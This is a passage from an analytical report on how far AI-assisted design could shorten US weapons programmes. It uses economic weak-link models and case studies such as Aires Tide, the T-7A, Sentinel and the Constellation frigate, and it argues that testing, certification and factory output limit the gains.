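When σ is one half, the exponent is one and the formula becomes 1 / (1 − *c*). This is the ceiling in Amdahl's law, with a cost share in place of a time share. The two match because adding up the times of sequential steps is mathematically the same as combining tasks with σ at one half. The lower σ is, the more restrictive the weak links are.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 for most of their calculations. At that value, infinite productivity in software, which is about 2 percent of the US economy, would raise output by less than 1 percent. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by a bit less than a fifth.

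If design is 25 percent of a weapons programme's cost, infinitely productive design would multiply output by 1.13 when σ is 0.3, by 1.33 when it is 0.5, and by 2.37 when it is 0.75. The last case would need something like simulation that can replace most flight tests. Economists' estimates of σ, or of its upper limit, come from data on labour and machines in the wider economy, so they help little in judging how much simulation can replace flying. The model also calculates output from a given budget, which is only loosely related to the date of a first delivery.

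The strongest evidence for weak links comes from computers. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, quotes Charles Jones's estimate that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of income paid to computers has fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000, as one would expect if computing became abundant and other things stayed scarce.

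Critics object mainly to the idea that weak links will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the model assumes a fixed set of tasks, and that its slow growth comes almost entirely from the low σ. Bayesian Investor also expects AI to be more general than Jones does, and so to leave fewer weak links. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed, but they allow new ways of doing each one, as when farmers moved from oxen to tractors. In their model, growth explodes once machines can do the last tasks. But if machines can never do 5 percent of tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent raises output by a factor of only about 3.6 when σ is 0.3.

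This disagreement applies fairly directly to weapons. Forces will still have to check that a missile works, but they might find a much faster way to do it or accept a weaker check. Someone who believes that AI can change how forces test, build and train should put little weight on a ceiling calculated from current methods. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from Charles Jones, reduces the question for any research field to the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. For weapons, the strength of the bottlenecks is probably the most uncertain of the three.

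Charles Jones (2026) warned in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but could speed up the risks, because breaking one link can be enough to damage a whole system. His example is a malicious user who turns an AI that is superhuman at software engineering against the financial system. Such an attacker does not need a factory or a trained force, so the ceilings calculated above for missiles would not apply.

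All of these calculations assume that the amount of design work stays the same. Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's law, describes using extra capacity to do more work in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents, and Tate suspected that weapons programmes used earlier engineering tools this way. In the 132-month example, if officials responded to design that is ten times faster by asking for a weapon that needs ten times as much design work, the programme would still take 132 months.

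## What happened to weapons that were designed quickly

All of these calculations rest on assumed shares, which real projects can test. AI-designed hardware is too new to have a long record, but over the past decade the Pentagon expected an earlier generation of computer tools to bring weapons into service much sooner. Enough time has passed to see what became of at least one aircraft designed with those tools.

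### Aires Tide

In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and maintains American nuclear warheads, announced a vehicle called Aires Tide. It is an 11-foot metal cone that carries instruments to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. It is not a weapon, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* describes it as a concept demonstrator that is not meant for production.

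Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA and so has an interest in the method's success, described how it worked in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (War on the Rocks, 2026). Engineers gave a commercial AI model the requirements for the vehicle and its payload, and the model generated thousands of options. Simulations on El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, narrowed them down. The engineers and the model then refined the remaining designs together, and people made the final choice.

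The model could also run the laboratories' simulation programs itself. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, gave an example in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. If he wanted a structure to hold a payload in place without heating up in the atmosphere, the AI would run the models, compare the results and offer him several choices. Setting up such runs by hand used to take most of an engineer's time.

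A 3D printer then made the metal shell in less than six days, as seven pieces nested inside one another. Sandia says it designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026, 4.8 times faster than the usual two years or so. NNSA (2026) claimed a larger gain, "seven times faster than traditional manufacturing", without saying which steps it was comparing.

Neither figure measures the speedup in design alone, because the project changed both the design and manufacturing methods. The five months also exclude some preparation. Williams wrote that an industry team spent most of a year installing its AI model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so that the model could run securely. If that took ten months, the first vehicle took about 15 months in all, a speedup of only 1.6 times. Later projects can use the same installation, so the higher figure is probably a better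 guide to them.

Only smaller versions of Aires Tide have flown. In May 2026 the team dropped two of them from a balloon at 32,000 feet over an Army test range in Utah and recovered one. Sandia said the vehicle it dropped on 19 May was half-scale. The full-size version went on display on the National Mall in Washington.

The drops could show that the vehicle was stable and that its sensors worked, but they could not reproduce the heat of re-entry. Even with no air resistance, an object falling from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres per second, while the warhead of a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at roughly 7,000 metres per second.

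An actual warhead takes much longer. NNSA is also refurbishing the W80-4 warhead for a new Air Force nuclear cruise missile, the Long Range Standoff weapon. GAO reports that the programme expects the first production warhead in fiscal year 2027 and aims for initial capability by November 2030. Williams wrote that warhead development takes years, and he presented Aires Tide as a model for future systems. He also argued that the method gets around the shortage of engineering talent. But Aires Tide drew on three weapons laboratories, a production plant and two of the government's best supercomputers, and Turner said one of the hard parts was sharing design files between the sites.

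Aires Tide may matter more for testing than for design. Williams said that an ordinary nuclear flight test vehicle costs $1 million to $2 million and that the laboratories must fit into a crowded military test schedule. Cheap vehicles that the laboratories can fly themselves would allow more tests.

### Speed on a component

Engineers at Chongqing University in China have reported a much larger speed-up, but only for selecting bearings. They described their system, ChatBearing, in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese defence engineering journal. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a site run by a Mexican university, it combines a language model with engineering calculation tools and industrial databases. It works out what a bearing must do, calculates the loads, selects a bearing and predicts how long it will last. The researchers say this takes under three minutes instead of several hours,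 and that the chosen bearings weigh less in total. They tried it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors, wind turbines and electric vehicles.

If "several hours" means about six, the job became at least 120 times faster, which saves about six hours. Completed programmes last 132 months on average, according to GAO, or about 22,000 working hours, so doing the job faster once saves about 0.03 percent of the schedule.

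The tool is more useful than that because engineers repeat such jobs. Suppose a helicopter's gearboxes contain 20 bearings and the team has to choose each one again ten times as the design changes. The tool would then save about 1,200 hours, or 5 percent of the schedule, if one engineer did all of that work while everyone else waited. In practice, several engineers share the work and other teams carry on, so the delivery date would move by less. The gearbox maker would still have to run the finished gearbox to check its predicted life.

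A speedup on one component is therefore hard to translate into a speedup for the whole weapon. A tool that makes one calculation a hundred times faster might shorten a programme only slightly or not at all. The design stage would get shorter if similar tools covered nearly all of the calculations and the design team could make decisions as fast as the tools supplied answers. Neither Aires Tide nor ChatBearing shows this happening on a complete weapon.

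### The T-7A trainer

*Digital engineering* means developing a weapon as a set of linked computer models that designers, suppliers and testers share. Engineers had used computer drawings for decades, but the hope was that these models would be accurate enough to replace much of the physical testing. The best-known trial is the T-7A Red Hawk, a two-seat jet for training fighter pilots that Boeing designed with the Swedish company Saab. The Air Force and Boeing promoted it as the service's first digitally designed aircraft.

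Boeing said its T-7A went from concept to first flight in about three years, and the prototype flew in late 2016. The Air Force awarded Boeing the contract in September 2018 and planned to have the aircraft in service in 2024. By April 2023 it had moved that date to the spring of 2027, according to The War Zone's *T-7A Delays Compound Pilot Shortage, Expose Digital Engineering Pitfalls*.

The new date also looks doubtful. GAO's July 2026 audit gives April 2028 as the end of operational testing of the aircraft's initial capabilities. If the T-7A enters service then, about 14 years will have passed since the design began. The three quick years up to the first flight would be about a fifth of that time. If AI had cut those three years to a tenth, it would have saved 32 months, which is less than the programme has since lost to delays.

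The War Zone compared the T-7A with the aircraft it replaces, the T-38, whose designers worked with slide rules. The T-38 entered service in March 1961, less than two years after its first flight in April 1959. The T-7A will need more than nine years from contract to service. Counting from its first flight would be a little unfair, since Boeing's prototype was an entry in a competition and waited almost two years for a contract.

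#### The escape system

The most persistent problem has been the ejection seat. The T-7A has to protect a wide range of pilots, including small and light women, and tests showed that the seat slowed its occupant dangerously fast when the parachute opened. Pilots might have suffered concussion as their visors tore off.

Engineers test an ejection seat by firing it, with a dummy aboard, from a cockpit on a sled that rockets push along a track. Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* reported that the next successful sled test after one in late 2021 came more than 15 months later, in February 2023. GAO expected Boeing to need several more rounds of redesign and testing, and the Air Force said at least seven more tests were necessary.

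The work went on for years after that. DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)* records another sled test in October 2024 and the first formal qualification tests in April and August 2025. By then, the Air Force had completed 17 of 22 planned test events. GAO reported that the programme planned to finish qualifying the system after the decision to start production, which it had scheduled for April 2026.

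#### Flight controls and testing

The aircraft also behaved in ways its designers had not expected, and the Air Force listed three discoveries of aerodynamic instability among the causes of the delay. One widely reported problem was wing rock, in which the aircraft rolls from side to side when its nose points steeply upwards relative to the airflow. Boeing says it has solved this. It also said that further discoveries of instability remain a risk in flight tests in the "non-linear" parts of the aircraft's range, where small changes in angle can have large effects.

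Computer models also tend to be least reliable in those conditions. An AI model trained on simulations would have the same weakness unless engineers also gave it wind-tunnel or flight data from those conditions.

DOT&E will not use data from Boeing's two prototypes in its final evaluation, because they differ substantially from the five aircraft that Boeing built for the development contract. The three-year figure for first flight therefore applies to an aircraft good enough to win a competition, and Boeing still had years of design work to do on the one the Air Force will use.

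GAO attributed the later delays largely to extra engineering analysis, software that took longer than planned, and test aircraft that could not fly for lack of spare parts and maintenance staff. DOT&E had expected developmental testing to finish by the end of 2027, a year later than its previous projection, according to Aviation Week's *T-7A Test Delays Continue, Production Decision Imminent*. GAO gives later dates of April 2028 for most of the testing and May 2029 for the lower-priority items. The first test that links an aircraft in flight with the simulators on the ground has slipped nearly three years, to July 2027.

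#### What the digital tools did and did not do

In May 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said digital design had been "over-hyped". He thought it was far more efficient than moving documents around, but that it did little to help predict how a design would behave if its makers had never built anything like it. "You end up having to do testing just as we always had," he told reporters.

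Will Roper, who had been the Air Force's chief buyer and the leading advocate of digital engineering, still believed in it. But he told The War Zone that it "isn't magic" and creates the new problem of whether to trust the models behind the predictions. He expected some of the T-7A's models to prove accurate and others to need more data. J.J. Gertler, an analyst at the Teal Group, warned that fast tools can also lead engineers sooner to a wrong answer, which they then have to back out of.

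Others blamed the contract. Boeing won it with a bid of $9.2 billion for a programme that the Air Force had estimated at $19.2 billion, and had to pay for any overruns. By 2023 Boeing had lost $1.1 billion. Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace analyst, suggested that digital engineering could not make up for a badly underpriced contract. Boeing denied that the programme was short of resources.

The contract probably explains some of the delay, including the shortage of spare parts and Boeing's slowness in fixing faults. The Air Force told The War Zone in 2023 that the causes of delay included "contractor inability to rapidly correct deficiencies". This weakens the case for digital design, because rapid correction was supposed to be its main advantage. Operational testers had made 41 recommendations by fiscal year 2024, and 37 were still open a year later. But even with a more generous contract,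 the designers would have needed sled tests to learn how the seat would treat a small pilot.

The T-7A is also a weaker test of digital engineering than its reputation suggests. GAO found that the programme uses a digital model but has no plans for a *digital twin*, a virtual copy that engineers keep updating with data from the real aircraft. Supporters can fairly say that nobody has yet tried the full method on a new jet. The T-7A's engineers also lacked the AI tools that the Aires Tide team used. Better tools might have shortened each redesign of the seat, but it is unclear by how much, because there is no public breakdown of how the 15 months between sled tests were split between redesign, building parts and waiting.

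### A missile that depends on its silo

Sentinel, the planned replacement for the American land-based nuclear missile Minuteman III, illustrates a different limit. The programme includes the silos, launch centres and communications as well as the missile. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that costs had passed the legal threshold for a critical breach, which forces the Pentagon to reassess a programme and either justify or end it. The Pentagon allowed Sentinel to continue in July 2024, and the Air Force has been restructuring it since.

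GAO put its analysis of what caused the cost growth in a restricted report, so its public audit does not settle whether the silos and construction work are to blame, as commentators often say. According to the audit, development of the ground systems is behind that of the missile. Engineers are still designing the launch silo and the launch control centre, and GAO expects the cost and schedule estimates to keep changing until those designs mature. The Air Force considers the missile the most mature part, although several of its components had problems in ground tests.

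The Air Force had planned to launch the first test missile from a silo in March 2028. It now intends to launch the first five from a pad above ground, beginning in 2027. The Air Force needs the missile to work from a silo, and the first such launch has moved back about two years, to the spring or early summer of 2030.

Even if AI had halved the time it took to design the missile, the first launch from a silo would probably still happen in 2030. Faster work on the silo could help more, because the silo is delaying the rest of the system. Some of that work is design, which AI might shorten, but the Air Force would still have to dig, pour concrete and lay cable at sites across several states.

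Software is another weak point. About 18 percent of the code existed by early 2026, and officials said that share had barely changed since late 2024 because the team had turned to working out what the software should do. An AI that writes code quickly would not have helped much unless it could also help officials settle the requirements. Officials also expect more code to need nuclear certification than they had projected, and faster coding would not remove that step.

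### A frigate that never finished its design

The Constellation frigate is the clearest recent case of slow design delaying a weapon. The Navy wanted to avoid a long design stage by making only slight changes to an Italian frigate already in service. It awarded the contract in April 2020 and planned to buy 20 ships. In November 2025 it cut the number to two, and it has since put those two under review.

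Navy officials told GAO that adapting the Italian design to the Navy's requirements took more effort than they had expected. By July 2025 the shipbuilder estimated that the ship was more than 1,100 metric tons heavier than first planned. The Navy considered raising the limit on the ship's displacement by 7.5 percent, which GAO said would probably affect speed and range. It also looked at reducing weight by removing backup systems, the primer on the steel and some of the firefighting capacity.

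Meanwhile, the yard had started building. The Navy had committed more than $3.4 billion to six ships before the shipbuilder finished the basic and functional design, which settles the ship's structure and the routes of its main pipes and cables. In September 2025, more than three years after construction began, the functional design was 87 percent complete.

The shipbuilder finished 87 percent of the design work in the 65 months after the contract, so at a steady pace all of it would have taken about 75 months. Construction began no more than 29 months after the contract. By this rough calculation, design would have had to go about 2.6 times faster to be complete before construction began. That speedup is modest compared with the tenfold figures in the earlier examples, and it could have saved the yard from building parts of the ship to drawings that later changed.

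The calculation assumes that the engineers' speed was the constraint. If they spent much of their time waiting for the Navy to choose between more capability and less weight, faster tools would have produced alternatives sooner but might not have sped up the decisions. The Navy also disputes the diagnosis. Officials attributed the cut to a change in strategy and said they had validated the design's maturity in May 2025. GAO called the outcome a predictable result of how the Navy had set up the programme.

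The Navy's next attempt at a frigate, FF(X), is meant to need less design work because it will use the Coast Guard's National Security Cutter with its hull unchanged. Officials say they have matched the requirements to a more limited mission, though they said something similar about limiting changes to the Italian frigate. If they keep to the plan this time, the Navy will save design time without better tools, but will get a less capable ship.

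Design work can also run late on an aircraft that already exists. Boeing is converting two 747 airliners into presidential aircraft, and the programme finished its final configuration design in October 2025, about six years after its critical design review. Mechanics could not do some of the modification work until engineers released the drawings. AI that helped produce those drawings sooner would have brought the aircraft closer to delivery, although Boeing also had trouble hiring mechanics and getting parts.

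### When design speed matters

Workers on the frigate and the presidential aircraft were waiting for drawings, but workers on the Sentinel missile were not. This is probably the most useful difference to look for in a new programme, because faster design gets a weapon fielded sooner when the people who build or test it would otherwise be waiting for the designers. An assessor can usually tell from the detailed schedule whether they are waiting.

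A weapon's design can also be settled before its technology is ready. The Army wants a new short-range missile to replace the Stinger anti-aircraft missile. Both competing companies settled their design approach in early 2025, but GAO reports that none of the critical technologies is fully mature, and the programme expects them to be ready only in the summer of 2028. The Army plans to start production a few months before that. Designing the missile faster in 2024 would have done little to shorten this schedule, but AI that helped develop the sensor or the motor might shorten it considerably.

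The next fair test of digital design may be the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which will do some of the Black Hawk helicopter's work. The Army has made it a "pathfinder" for digital engineering, and its programme, unlike the T-7A's, has begun work on a digital twin. The programme received two virtual prototypes in July 2025. The manufacturer, Bell, plans to move the first physical prototype to its test facility in early 2027 and fly it in early 2028, about two and a half years after the virtual ones arrived.

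Army leaders have already tried to shorten that interval. They ordered that the physical prototype be delivered at least three months earlier and that production start 18 months earlier, although a risk analysis had found that production could start as much as 18 months late. The aircraft is too heavy, and officials told GAO that the earlier delivery date has limited the weight reductions they can make to the prototype. The designers therefore seem to need more time than the schedule gives them, and tools that let them find and check weight savings faster would be valuable. The flights in 2028 will show whether the virtual prototypes predicted the aircraft's behaviour better than Boeing's models predicted the T-7A's.

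## Checking the limits set by testing and certification

A virtual prototype is useful only if it behaves like the real aircraft, and engineers usually have to fly the real aircraft to find out. Testing is therefore the first stage after design that can use up the time saved. Some tests are slow because of physics. Others are delayed by the lack of a free range, a target or a signed report, and money or better management could shorten those delays.

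### What each stage has to prove

The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), written by a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it does the job. A missile could pass verification but fail validation if its requirements didn't account for enemy jamming. Developmental testing roughly corresponds to verification and operational testing to validation.

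Test engineers ideally plan how to check each requirement while the designers are still dividing the system into parts. The makers then test components, subsystems and finally the whole weapon. Separate live-fire tests measure how well a vehicle and its crew survive hits and how much damage a munition does. Initial operational testing comes last, before full-rate production.

That last test traditionally uses weapons from the first small production batches, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains. So even if designers finish early, the most realistic test has to wait until a factory has built those weapons.

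DOT&E reported in fiscal year 2015, as in earlier years, that operational tests had found problems that developmental tests missed. In another analysis, DOT&E found that small operational tests held before the main one turned up the most new problems, about two significant ones per programme. Developers can fix problems more easily at that point, which is a good reason to have troops try prototypes early.

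### Tests that take a fixed time

The standard American test for mould on military equipment lasts at least 28 days because the spores need that long to grow. The salt fog test alternates a day of spray with a day of drying for at least four days. A programme can run such tests side by side if it pays for enough copies of the equipment, but it cannot shorten any of them much.

Aircraft structures also weaken over thousands of flights. To find out where, engineers put an airframe in a rig and bend it repeatedly with hydraulic jacks. The F-35 is designed to last 8,000 flight hours, and each version was to be tested for twice that. A rig builds up hours faster than real flying, but the test still takes years. In 2010, after about 1,500 simulated hours, engineers found cracks in a main bulkhead of the Marine Corps version and had to stop and work out a repair.

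Safety approvals need physical evidence too. Before a munition goes aboard a ship, safety reviewers want to know how it reacts to a fire or a bullet strike. One test heats the munition slowly until it reacts. For decades the usual rate was 3.3 degrees Celsius an hour, so a single run could last more than a day. An airworthiness authority certifies that an aircraft is safe within stated limits of speed, height and load. Test pilots approach those limits in small steps because vibration near them can tear off a wing, and engineers study the data from each step before allowing the next. AI could shorten that analysis but not the flights themselves.

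Statistics set another minimum. If every test shot succeeds, the number of shots needed to show a reliability *R* with confidence *C* is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To be 80 percent confident that a missile works at least 90 percent of the time, testers need 16 successes in a row. If one shot fails, they need 29 shots in total. Showing 95 percent reliability with the same confidence takes 32 shots without a failure. These numbers don't depend on how quickly the missile was designed. Programmes rarely fire that many of their most expensive weapons, so they combine a few flight tests with component tests and simulation.

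### What simulation can replace

Simulations simplify the physics, and engineers adjust the simplified parts until the results match measurements. The results are usually good between measured points, but far outside them the adjusted parts may be wrong, and the model may give a precise but wrong answer. This is one reason the T-7A's models predicted ordinary flight better than flight at steep angles.

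| Test | What simulation can take over | What still needs hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental flights | Most repeats at speeds and heights already flown | The first flights at new speeds, heights and loads |
| Fatigue | Choosing the loads and the places to inspect | Wearing out a real airframe |
| Environmental exposure | Estimates of heat and vibration | Corrosion, mould, ageing seals and propellant |
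| Live fire | Choosing the most informative shots | Measuring damage to a real target |
| Operational testing | Dense enemy defences and rare weather | Ordinary crews using and maintaining the weapon |

The Army's test command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges. Officials told GAO that the models let them run far more versions of a test, including in weather that the range doesn't have that day. Simulation can even be more realistic than live testing. The Joint Simulation Environment lets pilots practise against enemy defences that are too dense or too secret for an open-air range.

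But such a simulator needs accurate models of the enemy's equipment. In March 2026 DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report, warned that rival powers were developing weapons faster than testers could produce validated, detailed models. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. AI might help a team improve a jammer very quickly, but the team would still need spying and measurement to learn which radar to test it against.

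### Hypersonic weapons and the shortage of places to test them

Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and manoeuvre on the way. Ground facilities can usually reproduce only part of the heat and pressure, or reproduce them only for a short time. So developers need long test flights, and the United States has few places to hold them.

Most long-range test shots end in the ocean or on remote land areas. DOT&E says neither gives the data needed to judge how much damage the weapon does to a realistic target at full range. It wants overland corridors with impact areas on land, which would require the Federal Aviation Administration to make room in civilian airspace. Two ships that track missile flights over the Pacific are near the end of their lives. Congress provided $530 million in fiscal year 2025, enough for one replacement and part of the second, and DOT&E expects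 the replacements to be fully ready in fiscal years 2030 and 2031.

The first sled and flight tests of the Navy's hypersonic missile, Conventional Prompt Strike, had no realistic targets, so the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) still lacks enough data for even a preliminary judgement of the missile's lethality. The last phase of operational testing will come after fiscal year 2030.

The Army's version of these weapons, which it is working on with the Navy, is called Dark Eagle. DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* reports that the first successful flight from launcher to target took place in December 2024. GAO's 2026 audit found that the second battery, a unit with its own launchers, had slipped from the last quarter of fiscal year 2027 to fiscal year 2028. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) attributes this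 partly to production problems that delayed tests of a new missile variant. Designing the variant sooner would not have helped much, because the testers were waiting for missiles.

The Defense Daily opinion article *Why the U.S. Must Aggressively Step Up Testing of Hypersonic Weapons* counts only two tests of the American long-range hypersonic weapon in 2024. At that rate, the 16 successes in the earlier calculation would take eight years. The article attributes the low number to a culture in which officials treat a test as valid only if the weapon works, which discourages early and frequent testing.

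Testing capacity can be expanded. In 2025 Texas A&M University opened a half-kilometre range intended to fill the gap between wind tunnels and flight tests, and a Texas start-up, HY-SET, opened a facility for screening materials, according to Aerospace America. These should help engineers reject bad materials before a flight. *Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop*, a policy proposal, recommends that Congress fund a second hypersonic test track at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico and request a cost estimate for a flight corridor at White Sands. If AI produces many more hypersonic designs, building more test facilities may speed up fielding more than a better design model would.

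### Why the queue grows before the range is full

Waits become very long even when a range still has some capacity to spare, because requests arrive unevenly and some tests overrun.

In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait before a test is:

W = t × u / (1 − u)

Here *t* is the average length of a test and *u* is the share of the range's capacity in use. Suppose a range can run ten tests a year, so each takes 1.2 months. With eight requests a year, a design waits 4.8 months on average. With nine, the wait is 10.8 months, and with 9.5 it is almost 23. Increasing requests by less than a fifth makes the wait nearly five times as long.

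Real ranges are less random than this, because managers book slots ahead and let urgent weapons go first, which makes the others wait longer. Failed tests also add to the load, since each failed design needs another slot. If the range doubled its capacity, the average wait at 9.5 requests a year would fall to about half a month. So a force that expects AI to produce more designs should probably expand its ranges before they look full.

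### Whether testing causes the delay

The most direct evidence on whether testing delays weapons programmes is DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), which covers 115 programmes that had slipped by at least six months. In 87 of them, testing revealed performance faults that the developers needed to fix. In 26, the testers had trouble running the tests, for example because targets, ships or range time were missing, but all 26 also had some other cause of delay. Funding, scheduling or management problems affected 72 programmes, and manufacturing or software problems affected 61.

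DOT&E had a stake in this result. People who quote its study tend to miss that it measures delay against a plan, so a programme that plans three years of testing and takes exactly three years counts as having no delay. The data support the claim that running tests rarely makes a programme late by itself, but they don't show whether the planned testing was longer than necessary.

Some of the delays also had little effect on troops. The MQ-9 Reaper drone got its full-rate production decision more than seven years late, but deliveries continued as planned.

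GAO, which has no test office of its own, examined the related complaint that DOT&E's oversight slows programmes down. Military officials believed they had had significant disputes with DOT&E over 42 of the 454 programmes it oversaw from 2010 to 2014, according to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). GAO concluded that the effect on cost and schedule was limited.

The Patriot air defence system offers evidence for both sides of the debate over testing. Operational testing in 2002 showed that its PAC-3 version did not meet all of its key requirements. The Army used it in Iraq the next year anyway, and it did well against simple missiles, as expected from the test. Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. The Army later changed the software to address problems found in the test and the war.

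Whether skipping a test saves time depends on how likely a serious fault is. If an operational test takes four months, and a serious fault takes six months to fix during development but 24 months once units have the weapon, skipping the test gets a working weapon to units sooner, on average, only if the chance of a serious fault is below about 22 percent. In DOT&E's study, operational tests found faults in 49 of the 115 delayed programmes, or 43 percent. That share is too high for a typical programme, because DOT&E studied only delayed ones. Dividing by all 320 programmes on its list gives 15 percent, which is probably too low. The 22 percent threshold lies between these two figures, so for many weapons the case for skipping the test is weaker than it sounds, though in a war even a faulty weapon may be worth having while the developers fix it.

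#### Delays that offices create

Some test time is spent waiting for reports rather than running physical tests or fixing faults. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that, historically, programmes did not usually receive test findings until someone had signed the final report. Even if AI had let engineers redesign a part in a day, they would usually still have had to wait for the signed report to learn what the tests had found.

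GAO recommends involving testers when a programme is first planned, testing in repeated small rounds, giving testers the designers' digital models, and regularly asking users what they think. It found some of these practices in the Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases, but few in the policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which receive most of the money. It found no evidence that any of the eight programmes it reviewed had put these practices into effect. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Testers often lack money for their own digital tools and rely on each programme to buy them.

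### The cuts to the test office

The Pentagon has reduced the number of people who check the testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shed work that the law did not require. He said an internal review had found functions that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, and he expected to save $300 million a year. The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and now has 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

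The office also removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list. Some removals were harmless, because the Pentagon had cancelled the programme or merged it with another. Staff decided that other programmes no longer needed oversight. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 99 removals, including the Army's new rifle, in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. It noted that Congress created the office in 1983 after failures such as the M16 rifle's deadly malfunctions in combat.

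The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields, and that the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults had risen. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), they also worried that the services might use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. These views come from people who had just lost most of their colleagues, but the worry about the middle tier is specific enough to check.

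The cuts might not speed up the paperwork. By law DOT&E still has to approve the operational test plans of major programmes, and a much smaller staff could take longer to do so. The office also had trouble getting test data for about two months because work had stopped on a support contract. Nor do the cuts fix the shortage of test targets or the crowding at ranges. If they bring weapons into service sooner, it will mostly be because the services test less, and units may then find flaws in use that testing would have revealed.

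### Signs that a schedule hides test risk

The clearest sign is that production starts before testing ends. In 2014 GAO found that many major programmes were still doing this. The overlap can be reasonable when the untested part is small. The Army plans to start producing its new helicopter engine in fiscal year 2029, after the engine finishes qualification on the Black Hawk but before it finishes on the Apache. If the Apache tests reveal a fault in the engine itself, the Army may have to change engines it has already bought. To its credit, the Army delayed production by about three years to allow more time to fit the engine to both helicopters.

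A second check is how much time the schedule leaves for redesign after the last important test. The Army plans an operational demonstration of its upgraded Chinook cargo helicopter in fiscal year 2027, and GAO reports that the Army is looking for ways to start fielding more of them that same year. That would leave little time to fix any problems found in the demonstration. The risk is lower than for a new aircraft, because crews have flown earlier Chinooks for decades.

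Another warning sign is a fielding date that stays the same while test dates slip, as with the eight programmes mentioned earlier. An assessor can also ask whether the programme has booked its range and targets, and which real flights support any simulation used as evidence. A service can declare initial operational capability before operational testing is complete, so the declaration does not settle these questions.

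DOT&E does not expect to have enough data to judge Dark Eagle's combat effectiveness until early 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). The Army plans to field two more batteries by fiscal year 2028. The program is worth watching because, if the data reveal a serious fault, the Army will have at most about a year and a half to redesign the missile, build new ones and schedule range time to test them.

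## Checking the limits set by factories and shipyards

Testers can work with a few dozen copies of a new missile, but a force preparing for a large war may need thousands. Cycle time ends when the first units can use the weapon, so it leaves out most of the months a factory spends making the rest. The time to a useful number includes them:

T(N) = T₁ + B + N / r

Here *N* is the number of weapons the force needs, T₁ is the time from the start of the programme to the first weapon, *B* is the time lost while the production line builds up to its full rate, and *r* is that rate in weapons per year. A line that makes 600 missiles a year takes 40 months to make 2,000, and a line that makes 1,200 a year takes 20 months.

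A line that builds up steadily from nothing to 600 missiles a year over 24 months makes half as many in that time as it would at full speed, so *B* is 12 months. If the first missile arrives after 132 months, GAO's average for completed programmes, the 2,000th arrives after 184 months. If AI again saves about 30 months of design, the end-to-end uplift falls from 1.29 for the first missile to 1.19 for the 2,000th.

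Doubling the rate may also save less than 20 months, because a factory adds machines, suppliers and trained workers gradually. Suppose the line can raise its annual rate by only 300 missiles each year, whatever its final target. A line planned for 1,200 a year would then deliver its 2,000th missile about 44 months after production starts, eight months sooner than the smaller line, which would take 52.

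When a force needs only a few units of a weapon, as with the GBU-28 bombs of 1991, *B* and *N/r* are close to zero and design speed matters much more.

### What the war with Iran used up

The 2026 war with Iran is a recent example of how large *N* can be. In a 39-day campaign, American forces used about half of their Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles, and about a third of their Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*.

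The Pentagon has not published how many missiles it fired, so the figures below are outside estimates. Production rates and recovery dates come from CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. The Patriot usage figure comes from Small Wars Journal, and the other two usage figures come from Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*.

| Weapon | Number fired | Recent output per year | Planned output per year | Stock back at pre-war level |
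|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | 1,060–1,430 | about 650 | 2,000 | 2029 or later |
| THAAD | up to 290 | 96 | 400 | end of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | more than 1,000 | under 200 | more than 1,000 | late 2030 |

American forces get about half of the new Patriot interceptors, because 17 other countries use them and Ukraine needs them too. That is about 325 a year, so the 39 days used up between three and four and a half years of American deliveries. Replacing the THAAD interceptors fired would take about three years of production, even if Lockheed Martin sent none to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which are both waiting for theirs.

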